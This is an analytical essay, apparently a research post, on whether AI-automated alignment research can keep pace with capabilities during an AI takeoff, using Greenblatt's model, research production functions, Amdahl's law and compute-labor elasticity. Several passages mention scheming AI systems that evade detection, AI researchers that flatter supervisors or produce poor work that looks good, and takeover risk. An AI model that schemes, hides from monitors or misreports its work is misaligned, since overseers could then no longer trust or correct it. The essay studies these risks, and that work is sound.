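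But the systems doing the alignment work also improve during that time. Greenblatt guessed that systems one standard deviation better would be worth about a threefold speedup, and systems two standard deviations better about a tenfold speedup. He concluded that if ability rises steadily, alignment succeeds as long as the whole advance takes at least about 18 days. He thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that things would turn out fine at this stage.

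His 0.05 years is somewhat too short. If the systems work at their original speed for the first third of the advance, three times that speed for the second third and ten times for the last, they average 4.7 times their original speed. Twenty years of work then take 0.11 years, or 39 days. If their effective speed instead rises exponentially to 30 times the original, the average is 8.5 times and the work takes 0.06 years, or three weeks. The average would have to be ten times the original speed for the work to take 0.05 years.

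The correction somewhat raises the model's estimated chance of failure. Greenblatt's figures suggest about a 20 percent chance of failure if alignment needs 0.05 years and 65 percent if it needs half a year. A rough interpolation for 0.11 years gives between 25 and 35 percent, so success is still more likely than not.

However, most of the work happens very late. In the version with three equal phases, the systems do only 1.4 of the 20 years of work in the first 13 days, and more than 14 years in the last 13. Alignment researchers have done just 7 percent of the work when the first improved systems appear. If aligning those systems takes more work than that, the other 93 percent will come from AIs that nobody has reason to trust. Greenblatt recognized that alignment has to keep up with capabilities continuously, but his calculation has a single deadline at the end.

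In the model, a 1 percent share would give the company 20,000 systems working on alignment instead of 100,000. If only the total amount of labor matters, the same work would take five times as long, or a little over six months with three equal phases. Greenblatt thought it more likely than not that capabilities would have advanced by three standard deviations by then. So on his assumptions, 5 percent would probably be enough at this stage, but 1 percent probably would not. But if 20,000 researchers can make nearly as much progress in a year as 100,000, because many steps have to be done in order, cutting the share makes much less difference.

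Greenblatt presented these numbers as tentative. He called the 20-year requirement "one really stupid guess", though somewhat more conservative than his real view, and said that ability would probably not rise steadily. Thinking through examples had made the situation look worse to him, and he expected to end up believing the risk was higher. The model also excludes one of his main hopes, that aligned AI systems would warn the company's leaders and persuade them to slow down.

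### Replies to the model

Habryka noticed that Greenblatt's requirement had shrunk from a million AIs working for 100 years each to 100,000 AIs working for 20 years each, or from 100 million researcher-years to 2 million. Greenblatt answered that the larger figure was only an example of a situation very different from today's, and that the smaller one was closer to his best guess at what would remove most of the risk. He also said that a factor of fifty was within his margin of error. Habryka still disagreed with the estimates but found the smaller figure much less implausible, because he had objected to the idea that a company could get 100 million researcher-years of alignment work without slowing down.

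An uncertainty that large is enough to reverse the model's conclusion. The table gives the shortest time in which capabilities could advance by three standard deviations without getting ahead of alignment, assuming that only total labor matters.

| Speed of the AI systems during the advance | 5% share, 2 million researcher-years needed | 1% share, 2 million needed | 5% share, 100 million needed |
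|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Three equal phases, at 1, 3 and 10 times the original | 39 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| Smooth rise to 30 times the original | 3 weeks | 3.5 months | 3 years |

If alignment needs 2 million researcher-years, a 5 percent share is enough in all but the fastest takeoffs. If it needs 100 million, the same share is too little unless takeoff lasts years, the slowdown Habryka thought necessary.

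Greenblatt had treated the speed of takeoff as uncertain but the amount of alignment work as fixed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued that the two are probably linked. If capabilities research has diminishing returns to labor, takeoff is slow, but alignment research probably has diminishing returns too, since the two fields use similar methods. A slow takeoff would then provide more alignment labor in the cases where alignment needs more of it.

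Lifland said that this should push Greenblatt's probability toward one extreme or the other. For example, suppose a fast takeoff allows 10 units of alignment labor and a slow one allows 100, while alignment needs 5 units if it is easy and 50 if it is hard. If all four combinations are equally likely, alignment succeeds 75 percent of the time, failing only when takeoff is fast and alignment is hard. If fast takeoff always comes with easy alignment and slow takeoff with hard alignment, it always succeeds. If alignment instead needs 20 units when it is easy and 200 when it is hard, it succeeds 25 percent of the time when all four combinations are equally likely, and never when takeoff speed and difficulty are linked in this way.

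Greenblatt mostly agreed that the link exists but gave a reason it might be reversed. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that researchers can discover largely from first principles. If so, capabilities would advance very quickly once someone found it, and alignment could be especially hard.

People often assume the opposite of the link Lifland describes without noticing. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complains that talk of slow takeoff makes it easy to slip in other assumptions, such as that alignment is much easier. He would rather discuss specific milestones than takeoff speeds. The keep-pace condition supports his complaint, because a slow takeoff helps only if alignment research does not slow down with it.

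Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Greenblatt was too pessimistic about the stage before handoff. He argued that capabilities research will by then also require good judgment on tasks that are hard to check, so companies will have to develop that judgment in their AI systems anyway. Scheming could still make alignment research harder to automate, but Greenblatt had already counted that risk separately.

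Greenblatt replied that capabilities researchers find out sooner and more reliably whether an idea works. He also thought alignment research needs AI systems that are more committed to its purpose, just as a company's alignment researchers may need to care more about the mission than its other staff do. And a large population of AI researchers might gradually go wrong in a way that ruins their alignment work without making their capabilities work less productive.

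Shah agreed that capabilities research has better feedback today, mainly because its researchers can work on existing systems while alignment researchers have to wait for future ones. He expected this gap to be much smaller by the time of handoff. He also saw no reason to expect a population of automated researchers to go wrong in a way that damages only alignment. Greenblatt answered that the risk would matter even if capabilities research were equally likely to go wrong on its own. If there were a 10 percent chance that only alignment research went wrong and a 10 percent chance that only capabilities research did, the first would still add about 10 percentage points of risk. Shah thought those chances were much too high, because whatever damaged one kind of research would usually damage the other.

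They came closest to agreement on research into scheming itself. Greenblatt pointed out that a scheming system tries to avoid detection, so an AI studying a much more capable schemer would have trouble getting clear results. Shah accepted this for research on what causes scheming, but noted that a lot of alignment research does not need real schemers. Researchers can study what happens inside ordinary models, develop ways for AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, and test safeguards on models they have deliberately made malicious. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, added that it is unclear whether such progress would reduce the risk of scheming.

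Shah's argument is strongest for general research skills, which companies also need for capabilities work. It is weaker for scheming, because a company can get all the capabilities results it wants from a system whose alignment results are worthless.

### Whether alignment is at a lasting disadvantage

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one for capabilities and one for safety. They give some reason to expect alignment to keep up, because each safe generation of AI systems can help make the next one safe. But he argues only that safety work would probably fall behind without AI labor, not that AI labor would guarantee that it keeps up.

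A commenter on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the dangers of AI, doubts that the safety loop exists in the same sense as the capabilities loop. The commenter sees safety research as "at a permanent disadvantage", which further advances in capabilities are likely to increase. The commenter argues that AI systems may be less useful for safety research than for capabilities research, that companies have little incentive to change this, and that the remaining safety work may be no smaller than the capabilities work that leads to superintelligence. The argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. The commenter thinks the most plausible way for safety to narrow the gap is for capabilities progress to stall or be halted.

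If alignment needs at least as much labor as capabilities, as the commenter claims, any share below half is too small to keep pace, and a 1 percent share gives alignment only 1/99 of the labor that capabilities gets. If AI systems are also twice as useful for capabilities research as for alignment research, alignment needs at least two thirds of the labor. The commenter gives little evidence that the two need equal amounts of work, though, and mainly says there is no reason to think alignment needs less. Still, people who think 1 percent is enough have to explain why aligning a system should take far less research than making it more capable.

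A small share of AI labor might be enough for alignment to keep pace with capabilities for a few reasons. A final alignment method would end the need for new alignment research, while capabilities research would continue. Much of alignment may also be theory that needs labor but hardly any chips, in which case abundant AI labor would help it more than capabilities research. Companies also have commercial reasons to do some of the work outside the alignment budget. Customers want models that follow instructions and do not obey malicious commands hidden in a web page, and methods developed for those purposes may carry over to alignment. But companies under commercial pressure mostly fix failures that customers notice, so they would have no commercial reason to look further into a scheming system that behaves well in every product.

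The two loops also differ in what they produce. Capabilities research creates better AI researchers, who can then work on either problem. Alignment research makes those researchers' work safe to rely on, but does not make them more numerous or much more able. The safety loop therefore depends on the capabilities loop for its labor, while capabilities research can continue for some time without help from alignment, at least until misaligned systems start to damage the research or take over. This supports the commenter's view that the loops are different, but it does not show that alignment must fall behind. Alignment can keep pace if aligning each new system takes only a small part of the labor its predecessor can supply.

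Rogero disputes the idea of steady steps. To align even a fairly weak AI system, he argues, people would need such a deep understanding of how minds work that most of it would also apply to superintelligence. Alignment would then be a fixed amount of work, but nearly all of it would come before handoff, when AI labor is still limited, so the huge supply of labor afterwards would arrive too late to help. Greenblatt answers that handoff requires much less than the full alignment with human values that Rogero has in mind, and that ordinary trial and error might be enough.

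In the same discussion, Simon Lermen compared alignment to digging where nobody knows what is under the surface. If it is sand all the way down, enough workers with shovels will finish the job. If there is bedrock under the sand, they will make good progress at first, then stop until someone has an idea that more digging would not produce. Lermen thinks bedrock is more likely, because nobody knows how to approach some basic questions about keeping an AI open to correction. On that view, the alignment labor a step requires could increase suddenly, and success on earlier steps would give little warning of the increase.

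### How much capabilities research has sped up

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about the speed of capabilities research, which is only half of the comparison. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, but the estimate covers one company and only well-specified tasks. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which implies that it did not think it had done so yet.

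A doubling in the pace of capabilities progress matters for alignment only if alignment research has sped up by a different amount. If AI has made alignment researchers 1.5 times as productive and capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers get three quarters as much alignment work done per capability step as they did before AI sped up both kinds of research. If capabilities advance 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, they get about 15 percent more done per step, and at 3 times, the high end, they get half as much. The 1.5 is invented, and there is no widely accepted measure of alignment progress to use instead. METR's focus on well-specified tasks gives some reason to worry, because AI can probably speed up those tasks more than the conceptual parts of alignment.

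The doubling also suggests that the first stage of Greenblatt's model is ahead of schedule. He supposed that AI would make research labor three times as productive in late 2028. If METR's estimate is right, and so is Redwood Research's guess that doubling the pace of progress requires making researchers five times as fast, Anthropic may have passed Greenblatt's threefold mark two years early. The three years of safety research at ordinary speed would shrink to one. Even if the next two phases still took a year each, the total research before handoff would fall from 9.5 years' worth to 7.5, and handoff systems would arrive in late 2028 instead of late 2030.

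## Parallel work, diminishing returns and serial time

Under the keep-pace condition, every researcher-year is equally valuable, however many researchers work at once. But a thousand researchers who start on the same problem on the same day will have many of the same ideas and run some of the same experiments, so together they may make less than a thousand times the progress of one researcher.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why duplicating work is useful in manufacturing but adds little in research. A factory owner with twice the workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process. But if two research teams do the same work, they make only one discovery, because a second copy of a finding is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if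 they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. AI tools do not remove this difficulty, and *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that researchers using AI agents risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel.

### The research production function

Economists who study growth describe this effect with a research production function, a formula that relates research effort to the rate of technological progress. The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual version in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate it:

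**growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β**

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labor or another measure of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as a field advances. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers who work at the same time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling them less than doubles the rate, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

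Over a period short enough that A barely changes, the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ. If λ is 0.4 and a developer raises its alignment share from 1 percent to 10 percent, alignment gets ten times the labor but progresses only 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as fast.

| λ | Progress with 10 times the labor | Progress with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
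| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 178 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times |

A low λ makes abundant AI labor less valuable, but it also makes a small share less of a handicap. With λ at 0.4, a developer that cuts its alignment share from 10 percent to 1 percent loses 60 percent of its alignment progress, rather than the 90 percent it would lose if progress were proportional to labor. If alignment and capabilities would advance equally fast with equal labor, a 1 percent share would let alignment advance about 16 percent as fast as capabilities, rather than 1 percent as fast.

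This changes one result from Greenblatt's model of the period after handoff. If only total labor mattered, cutting the share from 5 percent to 1 percent would make the work take five times as long. With λ at 0.4, it takes 1.9 times as long. In the version with three equal phases, the work at a 1 percent share then takes 74 days instead of six months. A rough interpolation between Greenblatt's guesses about takeoff speed gives that share a slightly better than even chance of being enough, whereas it would probably fail if only total labor mattered.

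### Published estimates of λ

No one has published a widely accepted estimate of λ for alignment research, and estimates for other fields vary greatly. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined results from the economic growth literature and found an average of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labor.

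*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead assumes a λ of 0.75 for the whole economy, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. The paper acknowledges that λ is hard to estimate because its effect is difficult to separate from that of β. Research effort and technology have both grown fairly steadily, and from steady growth we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, which economists call r, the returns to research effort.

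Researchers have estimated that ratio, r, for AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. An r of 1.5 could come from a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, or from a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.2. In both cases, fully automated AI research would accelerate if nothing else held it back. But raising a field's labor tenfold would immediately multiply its rate of progress by 5.6 if λ is 0.75, and by only 2 if λ is 0.3. An estimate of r can therefore help predict whether takeoff will happen, but it doesn't show how much a larger share of labor would speed up alignment research.

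Erdil and colleagues report that analysts often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. The likely cause is poor measurement, since it is often unclear whose work counts as an input. Progress in computer chess, for example, might depend on the few people who write the leading chess programs or on everyone who studies game-playing software.

Applying any of these numbers to AI labor also requires a large extrapolation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in research effort of 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, or about 36-fold in total. In the 2025 estimate of labor after handoff, a 1 percent share supplies 30,000 researcher-years a year, 50 times what the field's 600 people supply, and that increase could arrive within months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that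 economists often treat λ as constant, but the paper does not make that assumption. If λ falls as the workforce grows, even 0.4 may be too optimistic for the largest workforces.

### A ceiling on parallel work

Trammell objects that the usual formula, with any constant λ above zero, allows progress to be as fast as you like if you add enough researchers. His example is a robot factory whose productivity is to be doubled. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

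He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labor or "parallelization technology", his term for the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining work. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are another. Once there is as much labor as these tools can handle, more labor adds nothing until the tools improve.

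Coordination is one reason for the limit. A million AI researchers need plans that do not overlap, and they must learn from one another's results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) relates the problem to Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project greatly increases the time they spend communicating. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950.

AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. But copies also share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI researchers whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do, but today's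 copies are much more alike than members of a human team.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic about adding researchers. It estimates that a developer could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by adding chips. It argues that automation could therefore speed up research far more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. But if λ is 0.4, having 20 times as many researchers makes progress only 3.3 times as fast, and if the developer is already at Trammell's ceiling, the extra researchers make no difference.

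No one knows where the ceiling is. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The result might not apply to conceptual alignment work, because agents can all see which version of a model trains fastest but may not know which theory of alignment deserves more work. If the ceiling for conceptual work is low, a 1 percent share might reach it, and a larger share wouldn't speed up alignment, which could still be too slow.

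### Soares on serial time

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that alignment is likely to run short of calendar years before it runs short of researcher-years. He was criticizing researchers who justified work that advances capabilities by claiming it advances alignment more. He thought some of them were giving up serial time to get more work that many people could do in parallel.

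He illustrated this with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, it might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but adding more people would not finish any of them sooner.

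If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the serial work. Research that brings AGI two years closer would then guarantee failure, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

Soares thinks many people can work in parallel on observing how AI systems behave. A large group could study the first artificial mind together and gradually work out what it was thinking. He thinks work that requires a theory of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them, is much more serial, and he places a lot of alignment research somewhere in between.

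His evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks fields often develop around subtly wrong concepts. The next generation learns enough from them to understand the problem but is young enough to find a new approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that any number of people could complete them in five years. He considers even the 25 years in his model optimistic for this kind of work.

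He also doubts that anyone would have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without one researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the concepts. If he is right, the work of visionary researchers can't be added together the way hours of coding can. When ten people each understand a tenth of a new theory, none of them understands the whole theory yet, and if each works it out alone, they may take as long as one person would.

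Soares imagined a capabilities researcher replying that little calendar time would remain near AGI, but there would be many more researcher-years because the best minds would turn to alignment and money would follow. He answered that this assumes alignment needs little serial work. The same answer applies to a million AI researchers if they think no faster than people. His numbers are invented, though, and a few famous theories are weak evidence about how much of alignment is serial, because lone visionaries get more attention in histories of science than fields that advanced through thousands of small results.

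### How faster thinking helps

AI researchers may think much faster than people. Each of Soares's 25-year pieces would take six months at 50 times human speed, as the 2025 estimate assumes, or seven and a half months at 40 times, the speed in Greenblatt's model. This is a strong reply to Soares because faster thinking shortens even work that can't be shortened by adding researchers.

The speed of AI researchers also matters because of λ. The same 30,000 researcher-years a year could come from 30,000 AI researchers at human speed or from 600 at 50 times human speed. The 600 are about as many as today's human field, so they duplicate one another's work about as much as people do now and make progress 50 times as fast. With λ at 0.4, the 30,000 slower researchers make progress only 4.8 times as fast as the human field. If the field grew steadily from 100 people in 2018 to 600 in 2025, and the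 problems do not get harder, the slower group would match those eight years of progress in about 14 months and the faster group in about six weeks.

However, the speed of AI researchers may grow much less than their number. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in AI research effort might consist of 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In the paper's example, 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed become 30 million at 120 times. The fourfold speedup would be useful, but it would only cut the time needed for 25 years of human thinking from ten months to two and a half.

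Running AI researchers faster may also be a poor substitute for a new generation of researchers. A new copy of a model has not spent a career working with the old concepts, but it has the same training as the copies that have. If a fresh approach requires a newly trained model, each new generation takes at least as long as the training.

### Amdahl's law

Even very fast researchers have to wait for some things. Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with many processors, gives the effect on the whole job. If a fraction f of the original time can go S times faster and the rest cannot speed up at all, then:

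**overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ S)**

Suppose a project takes ten years: nine years of thinking and one year of waiting that nobody can shorten. If thinking becomes 50 times faster, the nine years shrink to about two months, but the whole project still takes a little over 14 months, which is about 8.5 times faster than before. Even if thinking took no time at all, the project would still take a year, so it can never go more than ten times faster.

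| Part of the original time that cannot be sped up | Speedup with thinking 50 times as fast | With thinking 120 times as fast | Maximum speedup | Time for 25 years of work, with thinking 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 times | 55 times | 100 times | 9 months |
| 10% | 8.5 times | 9.3 times | 10 times | 3 years |
| 30% | 3.2 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 8 years |

The speedup is even smaller if AI can help with only a minority of the work. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) calculates that doing 40 percent of a job 90 times faster makes the whole job only about 65 percent faster. The economist Benjamin Jones lists similar quantities in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*: the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

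Amdahl's law weakens the reply to Soares but does not refute it. He considers theory the most serial work, and theory is mostly thinking. If only 1 percent of it is unavoidable waiting, 25 years shrink to nine months. Experiments involve more waiting, but they are easier to divide among researchers. The hardest case for AI labor is research that alternates between theory and long experiments, where each new idea depends on the last result.

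The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps in the same proportions, which they probably would not if thinking took very little time compared with waiting. They could spend the equivalent of months planning each experiment, run only the most informative ones and prepare for every likely result in advance. So even if waiting takes up a tenth of the elapsed time today, the work may not always need that much waiting.

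### What stays tied to the calendar

Training runs are the most obvious example, and Chan and colleagues report that they can take three months or more. Extra chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but as Trammell points out, many of the computations within each run have to wait for earlier ones. Completing that sequence sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips. Many alignment experiments use smaller models or brief additional training, so they finish much sooner. But a method that works on a small model may need to be tested on the newest large one, which can't happen until that model exists.

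Developers may find ways around long training runs. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving one model after its main training, and training methods that reach the same ability with less computation. They say there is no direct evidence of how much time-intensive processes could slow AI progress, and it is unclear how far these workarounds can go.

Long training runs also delay capabilities. If every advance required a new three-month run, AI alignment researchers working at 50 times human speed would have more than 12 years of thinking time during each one. That would help alignment keep pace, at least on work that needs no large experiments. If developers can instead improve a model every few days without retraining it from scratch, most of that extra time disappears.

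Institutions are even slower. Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and that many preparations need to start before the AI systems that require them exist. A fast alignment researcher could design a better test for dangerous models in an hour, but a government might need months to require it, and a company might need weeks to agree to delay a product. If people have to approve the research, their review adds more delay. Unlike training runs, these steps do not automatically slow capabilities, because a company can often keep improving its models in the meantime.

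### The case for hiring people now

If alignment mainly needs large amounts of ordinary machine-learning research, there seems to be no reason to wait for AI systems to do it. A critic made this argument to Greenblatt, who had said that such research could greatly improve the odds without any deep new understanding of minds. The critic knew of no route to alignment that consisted mostly of this work, and said that if Greenblatt knew of one, he should write it down and ask Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, to spend a billion dollars hiring everyone available who could do the research.

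At an assumed $500,000 per researcher-year, a billion dollars would pay for 2,000 researcher-years, almost as many as the whole field worked from 2018 through 2025. But if 2,000 new people did this work in one year alongside the existing 600, and λ were 0.4, alignment would progress only 1.8 times as fast. Diminishing returns are therefore one possible reason not to expect much from hiring many people quickly, but they would also apply to large numbers of automated researchers.

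Greenblatt gave different reasons. He saw alignment as a long list of things that would each reduce the risk, rather than a fixed list of necessary work that people could simply start on. He thought people should already be doing some of these things, but that much of the rest would be far easier with powerful AI systems to experiment on. The work was also hard to check and hard to scale up, so money alone would not get it done. He thought getting the machine-learning community to work effectively on the right things would probably be substantially harder than getting AI systems to do so.

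He guessed that huge amounts of this research, done very well at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50 percent to 5 percent. The critic thought this was too optimistic because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. If ten safeguards all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they are little better than one.

After reading a draft of Greenblatt's plan, the critic accepted that much of it could not start yet because it depended on studying AGI or something close to it. This answers the hiring argument for those parts of the plan, but it also means they have to be done when calendar time is shortest. The critic added that if a billion dollars of human labor would fail because the work is too hard to check, Greenblatt should also worry about whether AI systems can do it, since they may flatter their supervisors or produce poor work that looks good. Greenblatt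 agreed that AI systems could be harder to use than people in some ways, but his current best guess was that they would be easier overall.

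## Compute for alignment experiments compared with capabilities experiments

If a shortage of chips for experiments held back capabilities research more than alignment research, it would be easier for alignment to keep pace. If alignment is just as short of chips, much of its new labor will be idle because it cannot run the experiments it needs.

### Labor and experiments compete for chips

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips, so each one leaves slightly fewer for experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute devoted to running coding models for internal use grew 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent at the start of that period.

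Heavy use of AI labor is already expensive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile use tokens that would cost an outside customer more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.75 million, more than three times the $500,000 assumed earlier for a year of a human researcher's work. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

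If AI labor grows much faster than the supply of chips, each researcher gets very little compute for experiments. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, cites a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. At $500,000 a person, the salaries would pay for 1,400 people, so each had about $700,000 of compute. In the 2025 estimate of labor after handoff, a 1 percent share supplies 30,000 researcher-years a year. One percent of OpenAI's 2024 research compute is $10 million, or about $330 per researcher-year. Even a developer with ten times as much compute could offer only $3,300 per researcher-year.

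Greenblatt made a similar point when he gave that estimate. He wrote that the AI systems would have little compute for each year of work but could spend a very long time on anything purely conceptual.

### The elasticity of substitution

How much this shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics that combines labor and compute into a single measure of research effort:

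**research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labor, γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for missing compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

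With more time, researchers can plausibly save compute by designing experiments more carefully, running only the most informative ones and learning more from small models. But they eventually have to test their ideas, and more thinking can't replace the compute those tests need.

The effect of adding labor depends on σ. Suppose labor, compute and research effort all start at 1, with labor and compute weighted equally, and labor then increases a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. Even unlimited labor would only push it toward 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

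| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | no limit |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when labor grows tenfold and a very large one when it grows a hundredfold. A company whose AI agents have so far added only a few times the labor of its human staff has therefore learned little about what will happen during takeoff.

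Research effort replaces L in the research production function, so duplicated work still reduces the gains. With λ at 0.4, a hundredfold increase in labor speeds up progress by a factor of 4.2 if σ is 2.58, but by a factor of only 1.3 if σ is 0.5.

A company could also give alignment plenty of labor but few chips, much as OpenAI did with the team to which it had pledged 20 percent of its compute. Suppose alignment gets 5 percent of the AI labor but 0.5 percent of the experimental compute. With σ at 0.5, the formula implies that alignment produces 18 percent of the research effort it would produce with 5 percent of both. With σ at 2, it produces 43 percent.

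### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that time compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The two inputs are probably substitutes if companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, and probably complements if companies keep roughly the same mix.

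On this basis, they estimated σ to be 2.58. They also tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, rather than just compute. They measured the supply of such experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

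A hypothetical example shows why the two versions disagree. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls by 90 percent, and the largest training run grows 100-fold. A researcher's wage now buys 20 times as much compute. But an experiment on the scale of the largest run costs ten times as much as before, so the wage buys only a fifth as many. If the company uses far more compute per researcher, under the first version it seems to be replacing labor with cheaper compute, while under the second it seems to be paying for more expensive experiments because labor cannot replace them.

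The data are too weak to decide between these versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make its result badly wrong. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The estimates of σ stay the same if the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, but not if the true ratio changed over time.

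The higher estimate is also less robust than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell from 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are substitutes, to 0.89, which implies that they are complements. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which seems too generous for this one. The near-zero estimate stayed close to or below zero in every check. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

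The disagreement is mostly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so someone who tested it only at small scale would have underrated it. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they may get better at this. If experiments a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many, but that would be a one-time gain. To keep escaping the bottleneck as models grow, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are smaller relative to the largest models.

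Others have reasoned from the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that complements are common elsewhere. Epoch cites a 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, but it knew of no good estimate for AI research. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, people in this debate generally agree that σ is below 1 but disagree about how far below. Manufacturing is a loose comparison, since a factory worker cannot plan around a missing machine the way a researcher can plan around a missing experiment.

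Whitfill adds that σ might not stay constant. If it starts above 1 and falls as labor grows, AI progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

If labor and compute are complements, takeoff would be slower, which would give alignment more time. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1 and a fixed supply of chips, research effort reaches a ceiling. AI progress could then accelerate without limit only if discoveries became easier as the field advanced, which they find fairly implausible. Even a σ of 1 might be low enough to prevent acceleration. Anson Ho and Whitfill calculate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that fixed compute would then cut the returns to research effort to about a third. The estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the 1 at which AI research starts to accelerate by itself.

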